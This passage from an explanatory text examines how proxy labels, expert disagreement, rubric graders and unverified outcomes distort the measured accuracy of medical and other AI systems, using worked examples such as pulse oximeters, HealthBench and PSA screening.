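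Pain is also less obviously the better label. Medical costs are clearly a poor substitute for illness, but a radiologist's grade and a patient's report of pain may measure different things. Pain should presumably count when deciding who might benefit from surgery to relieve it. Using the network's score in place of the grade would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide. For a trial of a drug meant to slow joint damage, the grade might still be the better choice.

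### Instruments that err by group

Sometimes developers choose the right thing to measure, but the instrument measures it badly for some people, as pulse oximeters do for Black patients. An oximeter estimates blood oxygen by measuring how much light passes through the skin and converting the result with an algorithm.

Suppose an oximeter reads three percentage points too high for a patient with dark skin, and a hospital counts any blood oxygen level below 90% as low. If the patient's true level is 88%, the device shows 91% and the hospital records the level as "not low". A model trained and tested on such records can repeat the mistake and still score well.

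The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* contrasts this with the cost label because the two errors require different checks. A hospital can find an oximeter's error by comparing its readings with blood samples from patients in each group. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed the care tool's problem, because the tool predicted costs well for everyone.

The FDA warned in 2023 that oximeters could be less accurate on dark skin, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. In January 2025, the agency published draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which ask manufacturers to test their devices across the full range of skin tones. According to MedTech Dive, the draft also recommends more participants in each study but does not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many sold in pharmacies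 and online. The FDA expects some existing devices to meet the new criteria without major changes.

Van Alstin, in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, reported that the FDA expected to finish the recommendations in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *Pulse Oximeter 510(k) Map*, still described them as a draft in June 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. Chen also counts 726 pulse oximeters that the FDA cleared for sale because they were equivalent to devices already on the market. If the earlier devices had the same error, equivalence to them does not show that the newer ones are accurate.

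### Choosing between proxies

There are still good reasons to use proxies. They are cheap and plentiful. Obermeyer himself told Scientific American that cost sums up a person's medical needs very efficiently, and most insurance data already include it. Cost also suited a programme that partly aimed to save money, and the model trained on total costs was not much worse than the others at finding people who would need emergency care. Sometimes there is no alternative to a proxy. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so anyone predicting crime has to use arrests, reports to the police or surveys of victims, all of which miss some crimes.

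Abundant data can also make up for some errors. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as

measured value = true value + error.

If errors in the labels are random and average zero, they tend to cancel out over many cases, so a large, noisy dataset can be more useful than a small, careful one. Errors that lean in one direction for a particular group do not cancel out. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, where both sexes exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. A million profiles would still give the wrong difference in height between women and men. Similarly, health care costs understate illness in Black patients on average.

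The health measures in the study were imperfect too. The *Playbook* notes that a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count of chronic conditions also underestimates illness among people who have trouble getting care. If Black patients were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap in illness was larger than 26%.

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Many clinics use software to predict who will miss an appointment, and the label counts every missed appointment, including those of people whose bus didn't come. This is the right label if the clinic offers a lift to anyone with a high score. If the clinic double-books their slots, people with poor transport will be double-booked more often. Cost is likewise a suitable label for an insurer planning next year's budget.

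The *Playbook* sets out a practical test. With Jacobs and Wallach's warning about shared flaws added, it goes roughly like this:

1. Write down the decision that the system will inform, and what an ideal label for that decision would record.
2. Write down what the actual label records. Ask whether the difference between the two is likely to vary from group to group.
3. Sort people by the system's score. Among those with similar scores, compare the groups on the best available measure of the ideal, and not on the label itself.
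4. Repeat the comparison with other measures that have different weaknesses. Two measures that both depend on access to a doctor may agree for the wrong reason.
5. If the groups differ, train new models on other labels, then compare whom each model selects as well as how accurate it is.

The comparison in the third step has to suit the decision. When one patient gets a place in a care programme, another goes without, so patients with equal scores should be equally ill. In an emergency department, a first look at a patient is quick, so the *Playbook* gives more weight to how many critical cases the system misses in each group.

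A proxy is hardest to defend when the thing it stands for would be easy to measure. The *Playbook* cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which a prison system had set a minimum height and weight for guards because the job required strength. The US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against women, since the prisons could have tested applicants' strength directly. Hospitals rarely have such a simple alternative. If none of the available labels is close enough to the ideal, the *Playbook* advises them to collect better data and to consider suspending the system until they have it.

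## How reference answers are made, and what happens when experts disagree

After developers decide what a label should record, someone has to produce an answer for every case. For a photograph of a mole, the answer might come from a laboratory test, one dermatologist's opinion or a vote among six. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) argues that people always construct these answers, and that other reasonable choices would have produced different ones. The paper describes four sources: direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus and synthetic data.

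### Four sources of reference answers

People still decide what counts when reference answers come from direct measurement, which seems the safest source because it doesn't depend on opinion. Researchers who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. They therefore probably recorded a new crater as "not fresh" if they had no earlier image of the spot, however new the crater looked.

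Measured accuracy also depends on the list of permitted answers. To help choose a landing site for a rover, another team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. The team then grouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Much of the gain could have come from the grouping alone. The first model made 26 errors in every 100 pixels, and if 18 of them confused types that the new list merged, those errors would have disappeared without any improvement in the model. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can tell which list is right without knowing what it is for. If one of the broader types includes both firm ground and sand that would trap a rover, the second model's higher accuracy doesn't help the people planning the landing.

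Such choices can last for decades. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were limited. The smaller images have about 5% as many pixels, and thousands of later programs can read only images of that size.

When a task needs special knowledge, reference answers usually come from expert interpretation, and developers often reuse them without having that knowledge themselves. One well-known dataset, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), draws on an American field guide to describe 8,124 "hypothetical samples" of 23 species, rather than mushrooms that someone collected. The guide lists each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. The people who prepared the data merged the last two groups, so species of unknown edibility were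 labeled poisonous.

This rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat. In a test, though, a program that correctly called a harmless species edible would be marked wrong if the guide had listed that species as unknown. The dataset does not record which mushrooms were listed as unknown, so its users can't check how often this happens. *Mushroom Database*, a set of notes on the same data, gives a two-feature rule that classes a mushroom as edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and its spore print is not green. That rule makes 48 errors, for an accuracy of 99.41%. According to the notes, the field guide states that there is no simple rule for edibility.

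Crowds supply the reference answers when the task needs only common knowledge. For ImageNet, about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked whether a photograph showed a given thing, and the makers kept the photographs on which enough workers agreed. Leaving out disputed photographs probably made the test easier than a random sample would be, as Recht and colleagues' results also suggest.

In some image collections, the reference answers start as a program's guesses. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) uses Open Images, whose nearly 20,000 labels combine a program's predictions with human checks. If the program does not suggest "bicycle" for a picture, people may never be asked to confirm it. If that happens more often in pictures of women, the reference answers used to compare a new model's error rates for women and men will be skewed.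 Aka and colleagues therefore measure how much more strongly a model's outputs link each label to "man" than to "woman", which requires no reference answers.

Synthetic data give the most certain answers because researchers put the answers there. In one study, researchers inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans and tested whether software and people could find them. They knew where every nodule was, but they had also chosen how the nodules looked, so a good score might not carry over to tumours that look different.

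### Jaton's account of building a ground truth

Florian Jaton spent 30 months embedded with AI teams as a scholar and technician (*Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Issues in Science and Technology). He calls the work he saw there "ground-truthing". In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021), he divides it into three parts: defining the problem, choosing and preparing the data, and labelling the targets the system should learn.

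One of his examples is WIDER FACE, a dataset for programs that find faces in photographs. To give computers a problem they could solve, its makers defined the task as drawing a rectangle around each face. They collected 32,203 images. One person drew the rectangles on each image and two others checked them. The dataset stores each rectangle as four numbers, two for its position and one each for its width and height. A program is judged correct if its rectangles match these. Whether a face on a poster counts, or one half hidden by a hat, depends on what the makers and those three people decided.

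Jaton calls such outside references "biases". Like Johnson, he uses the word broadly, so that nothing can learn without bias, an idea he traces to 1980 work by Tom Mitchell, a pioneer of machine learning. He says people must still fight harmful biases. He proposes to describe the morality of a project by how far its makers hesitated over their choices and accounted for them. Hesitation alone will not improve a dataset, but an account of the choices behind the mushroom data would have helped everyone who later used it.

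Programs that learn without labels also depend on ground-truthing. Jaton looked at four award-winning papers on such programs, and all four used human-labelled datasets to show that their programs worked. In another case, researchers who sorted Facebook data into topics with a method that needs no labels still had to choose the number of topics, clean the data and decide what each topic meant.

### Experts who disagree with each other and with themselves

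Doctors often give different answers about the same image, and the same doctor may give a different answer on another day. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites two studies of pathologists. In one, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being clearly cancerous. In the other, pathologists who saw the same atypia slides twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

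Percentages like these can flatter the experts when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that two radiologists each call 90% of X-rays normal. Even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

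If the two radiologists actually agree on 86% of X-rays, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites similarly low values from real medicine, including 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood, from recordings of brain activity.

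Errors in the reference answers can make a worse system score higher than a better one. Suppose the reference answers to a yes-or-no question come from experts who are right in 90% of cases. A perfect system would score 90%. A system that is also right in 90% of cases, but whose mistakes are independent of the experts', would match the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so it would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A system that had learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%.

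### What a majority vote discards

The usual remedy is to ask several experts and take the majority answer. If five radiologists vote three to two that an X-ray is urgent, the X-ray gets the same label as one they all call urgent, and training pushes the model's score for both towards 1. If the developers trained on the share of votes instead, the penalty on the first image would be lowest at a score of 0.6, by the same arithmetic as for the selectors at St George's, and the score would reflect the doctors' disagreement.

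This method is called soft labelling. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends it after considering how trained pathologists can classify the same bone marrow cell differently. A model trained on only one annotator's labels learns that person's version of the standard.

Taking the majority is also only one way to merge opinions. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists several ways to combine the outlines that experts draw around a mole. Researchers may count a pixel as part of the mole if any expert included it, if most did, or only if all did. For example, 800 pixels might be included by all three dermatologists, 1,000 by at least two, and 1,200 by at least one. A program that marks only the shared 800 would find 100% of the mole if all three experts must agree, 80% by majority vote, and 67% if one expert is enough.

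Barbara Plank, who studies language technology at LMU Munich, thinks the field is too quick to treat these differences as noise. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because, in her view, "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. For example, someone who is asked whether everything is OK might reply that she is just mad at her agent. One annotator could reasonably take this as a yes and another as a no. Plank distinguishes these cases from errors, such as slips of attention. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's label, even if only for a small part of a dataset. She also complains that most papers on learning from variation still score their models against a single answer for each item.

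Basile and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In "weak perspectivism", researchers gather many opinions and then combine them into one answer per case. In "strong perspectivism", they keep all the opinions through training or testing. Basile and colleagues recommend the approach for medicine as well as language, partly because the majority can be wrong about a hard case when few of the people labelling it are experts.

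The strong version is convincing for the remark about the agent, since there may be no further fact about whether it means yes. It's less convincing for a tumour, because the patient is either ill or not, and after a three-to-two vote a biopsy may show that the two were right. The votes are still worth keeping because they show which patients most need the biopsy. But they don't explain why people differed, and with only a few votes per case, it's hard to tell a careless annotator from a thoughtful dissenter. Plank herself lists distinguishing errors from real variation as an open challenge.

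### Scoring skin diagnoses against uncertain answers

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, measured what happens to a system's score when its developers admit that the reference answers are uncertain. The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, used photographs of skin with 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists ranked the conditions that they thought plausible. Six of them gave these answers for one growth:

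| Dermatologist | Ranked answers | Points for haemangioma | Points for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1. pyogenic granuloma; 2. haemangioma; 3. melanoma | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 1. angiokeratoma; 2. atypical naevus | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1. haemangioma; 2. melanocytic naevus, melanoma or bruising | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | 1. haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1. melanoma | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1. haemangioma; 2. melanoma; 3. melanocytic naevus | 1 | 1/2 |
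| Total | | 3.50 | 3.33 |

As in earlier studies of this dataset, a condition gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Here, tied conditions each get full points. Haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, scores slightly higher than melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and becomes the only correct answer.

Stutz and colleagues compared two models that each listed three conditions for this growth. Both lists included haemangioma, so both were correct under the old method. But the first model's list left out melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists had mentioned.

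Instead of fixing one answer, the researchers used a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible versions of the answers. The less they trusted the dermatologists, the more these versions varied. Then

adjusted accuracy = average over all cases of the share of versions whose top condition is on the system's list.

For this growth, the model that listed melanoma scored 99% or 100%, depending on the statistical method. The one that omitted it scored 52% or 70%.

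At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had highly uncertain reference answers. With trust in the dermatologists set at a medium level, a model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of those answers. The old method usually gave a higher accuracy than the adjusted one. When Stutz and colleagues required a model to match the two or three most plausible conditions, rather than only include the top one, accuracy fell much further and the ranking of their four models changed. How the test handles uncertainty could therefore affect which model a developer chooses.

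The adjusted figure depends on how much the dermatologists can be trusted, which nobody knows, so the researchers could only report results for a range of assumptions. They also discussed the most disputed cases informally with two other dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and little of it to mistakes. People disagree less about everyday photographs. When 50 people labelled each test image in CIFAR-10, their answers were noticeably uncertain for only about 178 images.

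Disputed cases can also affect comparisons between software and doctors. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) sorts one system's results by how well a panel of three dermatologists agreed. When the panel was unanimous, its answer was among the system's top three in 82% of cases, compared with 92% for the dermatologists tested alongside it. When all three panel members disagreed, the figures were 63% and 62%. Because the gap disappeared when the reference answers were least certain, a test with more disputed cases would make the system look closer to a human expert.

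### Doctors' rubrics and model graders

A chatbot's reply to a medical question is too long to match against a single label, so doctors write a rubric, a list of things a good or bad reply might contain, with points for each. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench from 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, some machine-generated, and 48,562 rubric criteria.

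Suppose a user describes chest pain, and a rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −8 for suggesting that he take a painkiller and wait. A reply that does all three gets 7 of a possible 15 points, or 47%. If the doctor who wrote the rubric had considered the painkiller advice a smaller mistake, worth −3, the same reply would get 80%.

Marking every reply by hand would take physicians far too long, so a language model, GPT-4.1, marks whether a reply meets each criterion. To check its marking, OpenAI had physicians mark a sample, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the results. The sample contained 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 94% of the cases had only two physicians, so most disagreements had no majority.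 GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few unusually strict doctors did not cause the disagreement. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Clearer conversations might reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

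A grader may not be good enough even if it agrees with doctors as well as they agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with Gemma-4-31B, which also passed this test, scoring 0.698 for agreement with physicians against the physicians' own 0.672. Yet the new grader gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 more on the hardest questions. The difference also varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a fixed number would not correct it.

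That is a large difference for these tests. When *HealthBench Professional*, a 2026 successor, launched, less than five points separated GPT-5.4 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians wrote the new test's conversations, which cover consultations, paperwork and research, and at least three physicians worked on each rubric until they settled it. This should remove some individual quirks, but a settled rubric, like a majority vote, no longer shows where the physicians disagreed.

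The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the chatbot scored 59.0 and physicians' written answers scored 43.7 on the benchmark, which OpenAI also built. The chatbot may well have given better answers, but rubrics of this kind could also favour a long, comprehensive reply over the short one that a busy colleague would want.

Newer tests use other sources for their reference answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) takes its reference conclusions from systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, rather than from one physician's view. It uses only reviews published from July 2026, so the major commercial models are unlikely to have been trained on them. However, its author drafted the rubrics, and physicians have not finished checking them. LiveMedBench adds new cases every week and generates its rubrics automatically.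 *STABLEVAL* (2026) keeps the disagreement among judges and estimates how strict and reliable each judge is, whether a person or a model.

### Objections to calling every ground truth a construction

Högberg and colleagues point out that other choices would have led to a different dataset, contrary to the view that good datasets simply mirror nature. But a dataset that depends on choices can still record facts. The researchers ask whether counting unknown mushrooms as poisonous introduced errors, and that question makes sense only if those mushrooms really are poisonous or harmless, whatever the label. In the Mars example, by contrast, a list of five types and a list of 14 can both describe the same ground correctly.

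Others see the expert as a reliable sensor, like a thermometer. Högberg and colleagues object that experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, so an expert is not always right. But thermometers vary too, and an average of several imperfect readings can be very useful if their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove an error that the experts share, such as one built into the radiologists' scale for knee arthritis.

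They argue that nothing can remove the element of choice, not even more data or more kinds of data. They are right about more of the same data, since a million extra mushrooms with the same merged label would preserve the same mistake. But a different kind of data can help much more, as a biopsy could by settling whether the growth in the table was a melanoma. The dermatologists who spoke to Stutz and colleagues cited missing information as a cause of disagreement, and the physicians' marks on HealthBench also suggest that it is one. People would still choose which tests to run, but fewer answers would depend on whom they asked.

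Högberg and colleagues also consider the objection that documenting all these choices is too much work, and they reply that reliable results require it. Building several reference datasets for one problem, as they recommend, would take a lot of work. Other improvements would take little. For example, keeping "unknown edibility" as a separate answer in the mushroom data would have required only one more letter code.

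## The argument that accuracy is relative, and where it stops

The same system can get a different score when developers change the cases, the label or the experts who supply the answers. Some researchers conclude that accuracy is relative. The argument has three premises:

1. An accuracy figure compares a system's outputs with reference answers, on a chosen set of cases and by a chosen measure.
2. People can often defend more than one choice of answers, cases or measure.
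3. A different choice can change the figure, and can change which of two systems scores higher.

If all three are true, an accuracy figure is incomplete without its reference, just as "the station is two kilometres away" is incomplete until we know where the speaker is standing. Högberg and colleagues make a similar point with the term "situated reliability", meaning that a dataset is reliable only in a given context.

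This is a weak reading of "relative", and it doesn't imply that the station has no location. The premises don't support the stronger reading, which says that no reference is better than any other and that it therefore makes no sense to ask which of two scores is closer to the truth.

Nobody disputes how accuracy is calculated, and more than one set of answers can be defensible, as with the maps of Mars. The claim about rankings needs more support, because a change of reference might move every system's score by the same amount, and a hospital choosing between two systems could then ignore it. Changing the mix of cases can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two handwriting programs. Errors in the reference answers can also reverse one, but only under certain conditions.

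### What wrong reference answers do to a score

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Call the system's true accuracy *a* and the share of wrong labels *e*, and suppose that the system's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels. As with the experts who were right in 90% of cases, the output matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

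measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 8% of the labels are wrong, a system that is right for 95% of patients will score 87.8% (0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08). A weaker system that is right for 90% will score 83.6%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 5 points to 4.2, but the better system still scores higher.

This holds for any two systems whose mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. The formula equals *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), which rises with *a* as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If exactly half are wrong, every system scores 50%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answers are uncertain enough.

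Developers who know *e* can also work backwards:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*),

which turns 87.8% back into 95%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version for people who check a model's answers, since they may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the checkers mark as right, and *α* the share of wrong answers that they also mark as right. Then

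measured accuracy = *s* × *a* + *α*(1 − *a*).

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly, and its checkers accept 98% of its right answers (*s*) but also 20% of its wrong ones (*α*), perhaps because the wrong ones sound convincing. Its measured accuracy is 0.686 + 0.06 = 74.6%. Checking ten times as many answers would not bring that figure any closer to 70%. The developers could recover the 70% by subtracting *α* from the measured accuracy and dividing by *s* − *α*, but only if they knew both rates. To estimate those rates, they would need more reliable reference answers for at least some of the questions.

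The ranking can change when the system and the labels make the same mistakes, as when a system copies its experts. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) deals with this by calculating a best and a worst case for a diagnostic model's sensitivity and specificity. The same method works for accuracy. With 8% of labels wrong, the system that is right for 95% of patients could score anywhere from 87%, if its mistakes never coincide with those in the labels, to 97%, if they always do. The system that is right for 90% could score as much as 98%, and so rank above the better system.

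### Forty ill patients whom nobody tested

In an extreme hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Doctors tested 60 of these and recorded them as ill. They never tested the other 40, so the hospital's records list them as healthy. One system has learned to reproduce the records exactly, and another finds all 100 ill patients.

| | System that copies the records | System that finds every ill patient |
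|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 60 ill patients recorded as ill | 60 | 60 |
| Flags among the 40 ill patients recorded as healthy | 0 | 40 |
| Flags among the 900 healthy patients | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy measured against the records | 100% | 96% |
| Share of patients it is right about | 96% | 100% |

A hospital that tested the two systems against its own records would buy the one that misses 40 ill patients. It would believe this system had a sensitivity of 100%, when the real figure is 60%. The other system would appear to raise 40 false alarms.

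The 40 patients may not be a random group. If doctors were slower to test women than men, most of the 40 would be women, and the system's perfect score would not show that it mostly failed women.

The example shows that changing the reference can reverse a ranking. It also depends on there being a fact about who is ill. Without that fact, we could not say the records were wrong about the 40 patients, and the last row of the table would be meaningless.

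### One set of decisions, two sets of answers

In a real case, nobody may know which reference is right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Each student judged them once alone and once with advice from a deliberately imperfect image classifier. The researchers then scored the same decisions twice.

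Baltay and colleagues took one set of answers from the public archive that supplied the X-rays, which classed 25 of the knees as healthy and 25 as arthritic. The other set came from a radiologist and two trainees, who graded the images independently and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. This panel put 23 of the 50 knees in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. It also classed as arthritic five knees that the archive had classed as healthy. In their main analysis, the researchers left out the doubtful knees and scored the other 27.

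| | Archive's labels (50 knees) | Panel's answers (27 knees) |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Students with the classifier | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Classifier alone | 70.0% | 77.8% |

The classifier clearly helped the students if the archive's labels are taken as correct, and it scored higher alone than the students did with its help. If the panel's answers are used instead, the classifier alone scores lowest, and the improvement in the students' accuracy is no longer statistically significant in the main model. I would not read much into the new order, because the three figures on the right are close together and there are only 27 images. A program that always answered "arthritis" would also have scored 77.8%.

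Much of the difference comes from which knees the researchers scored. Judged by the archive's labels, the students also showed no significant benefit on the 27 clear knees alone. By the same labels, seeing the classifier's advice raised their accuracy by 7.7 points on the doubtful knees and by only 2.5 on the rest. The classifier had learned from labels in the same archive, so its advice moved the students towards the archive's answers on the knees that the panel could not classify. When Baltay and colleagues scored all 50 knees, the benefit almost vanished if they counted the doubtful ones as healthy, and was small and not significant if they counted them as arthritic.

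A side finding also depended on the reference. More extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the archive's labels, but this link disappeared when they were scored against the panel's answers.

Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was right and the archive wrong. Before their discussion, the panel's members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grade (kappa 0.18), and they tended to give higher grades than the archive. The experiment is good evidence that two defensible references can lead to different conclusions, but it can't show which conclusion to believe.

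### Reference values in metrology and medicine

The idea that accuracy depends on a reference is familiar in metrology, the study of measurement. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a test result and the true value. A note adds that in practice people use an "accepted reference value" instead. This value can come from scientific theory, from experiments by a national or international organization, or from joint experiments under a scientific or engineering group. If none of these is available, laboratories can use the average of a specified set of measurements.

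So the definition keeps the true value, although nobody can look it up, and the standard treats a plain average as a last resort. (It also prefers the word "trueness" for the absence of bias. According to its introduction, "bias" had met with philosophical objections from doctors and lawyers, among others.)

Medicine has a similar idea in the reference standard. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) acknowledges that opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as the best available, but it does not let manufacturers use just any comparison. If a reference standard exists, they should use it. If applying it to every patient is impractical, they should apply it to some and adjust the results. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, ideally before anyone collects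 a specimen.

When even that is impossible, the FDA recommends that manufacturers do the same arithmetic but call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", and describe the method they compared the new test with. The invented hospital in the X-ray example would then report 80% positive agreement with a program that reads radiologists' reports, rather than a sensitivity of 80%. This description is more accurate, though it sounds much less impressive.

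The change of name matters because, as the FDA puts it, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." A new test may agree poorly with the old one because it is better or because it is worse, and the agreement figures alone can't distinguish the two. The figures also depend on which test is used as the reference. If the old test is positive for 50 people, the new one for 45, and both for 40, the new test's positive agreement with the old is 40 / 50 = 80%, while the old test's agreement with the new is 40 / 45 = 89%.

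Machine learning practitioners usually skip this distinction. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) calls their usual practice the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, in which a model is 100% accurate if and only if it matches every label in the test set. Tal, a philosopher who studies measurement, thinks this conception is useful for checking a model during development but misleading when reported to doctors, who take "accurate" to mean what it means for a blood test.

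### Deaths, biopsies and the patients without one

An obvious objection to the strong reading of "relative" is that some records are right. A patient who died is dead, whatever experts think, and a laboratory can find cancer cells in a tissue sample. A reference made from deaths or biopsies therefore seems simply better than one made from opinions.

Defenders of the strong reading can reply that doctors do not take biopsies from everyone. In prostate cancer screening, doctors recommend a biopsy only if the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in a man's blood is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that this leaves little information on whether men below the threshold have cancer. The resulting error is called verification bias.

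Some invented numbers show how large it can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have cancer, and a blood test flags 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy men. Doctors biopsy all 150 flagged men and a random tenth of the other 850. They find four cancers among these 85 unflagged men.

| | Biopsied men only | All 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60 / 64 = 94% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Specificity | 81 / 171 = 47% | 810 / 900 = 90% |

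Both figures from the biopsied men are badly wrong, even though every biopsy result in this example is correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, in which sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low when doctors mostly verify positive results. It also describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether a clot became apparent later.

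The bias can be large in practice. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* used cancers that appeared between screenings to estimate how many the PSA test had missed. With this correction, the test's sensitivity at a threshold of 4 fell from 86.3% to 55.4%, and its AUC from 0.959 to 0.770.

Biopsies can also be wrong. *IP1-PROSTAGRAM*, a study that compared several screening tests for prostate cancer, treated biopsy as accurate, but *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* acknowledges that the study did not check its biopsy results with repeat biopsies or long-term follow-up.

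### Outcomes that a decision hides

Outside medicine, researchers usually call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company whose loan officers decided who got small loans. If a program would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could check whether the borrower repaid, but it had no repayment record for loans that the program would have approved and an officer refused.

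Suppose a program would approve 700 applicants. The officers had approved 600 of them, of whom 540 repaid, and had refused the other 100. If all 100 would have defaulted, the repayment rate for the program's approvals would be 540 / 700 = 77%. If all 100 would have repaid, it would be 640 / 700 = 91%. If the repayment rate for all the officers' loans was 85%, no one could tell from the records whether the program chooses better or worse than they do.

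The missing outcomes also affect people unequally. D'Amour points out that loans that go bad are visible mistakes and mostly harm the lender, while refusing people who would have repaid is an invisible mistake that mostly harms the applicants. A lender relying on its own records will therefore see its own losses much more clearly than theirs. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, add that wrongful refusals are hard to correct, for the same reason as the rejections at St George's.

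Courts have the same problem with bail. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a judge can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing him. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, child welfare, policing and wildlife conservation.

Deaths are hard to miscount, but predicting them may not tell doctors what they need to know. Tal discusses a project from the 1990s in which Rich Caruana and others trained systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. A neural network did well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another system, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

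The rule was true of the records because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. They gave asthmatic patients extra treatment, often in intensive care, and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The doctors wanted to know how patients would do if they all received the same treatment, but records of deaths don't contain that information.

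### How to tell a better reference from a worse one

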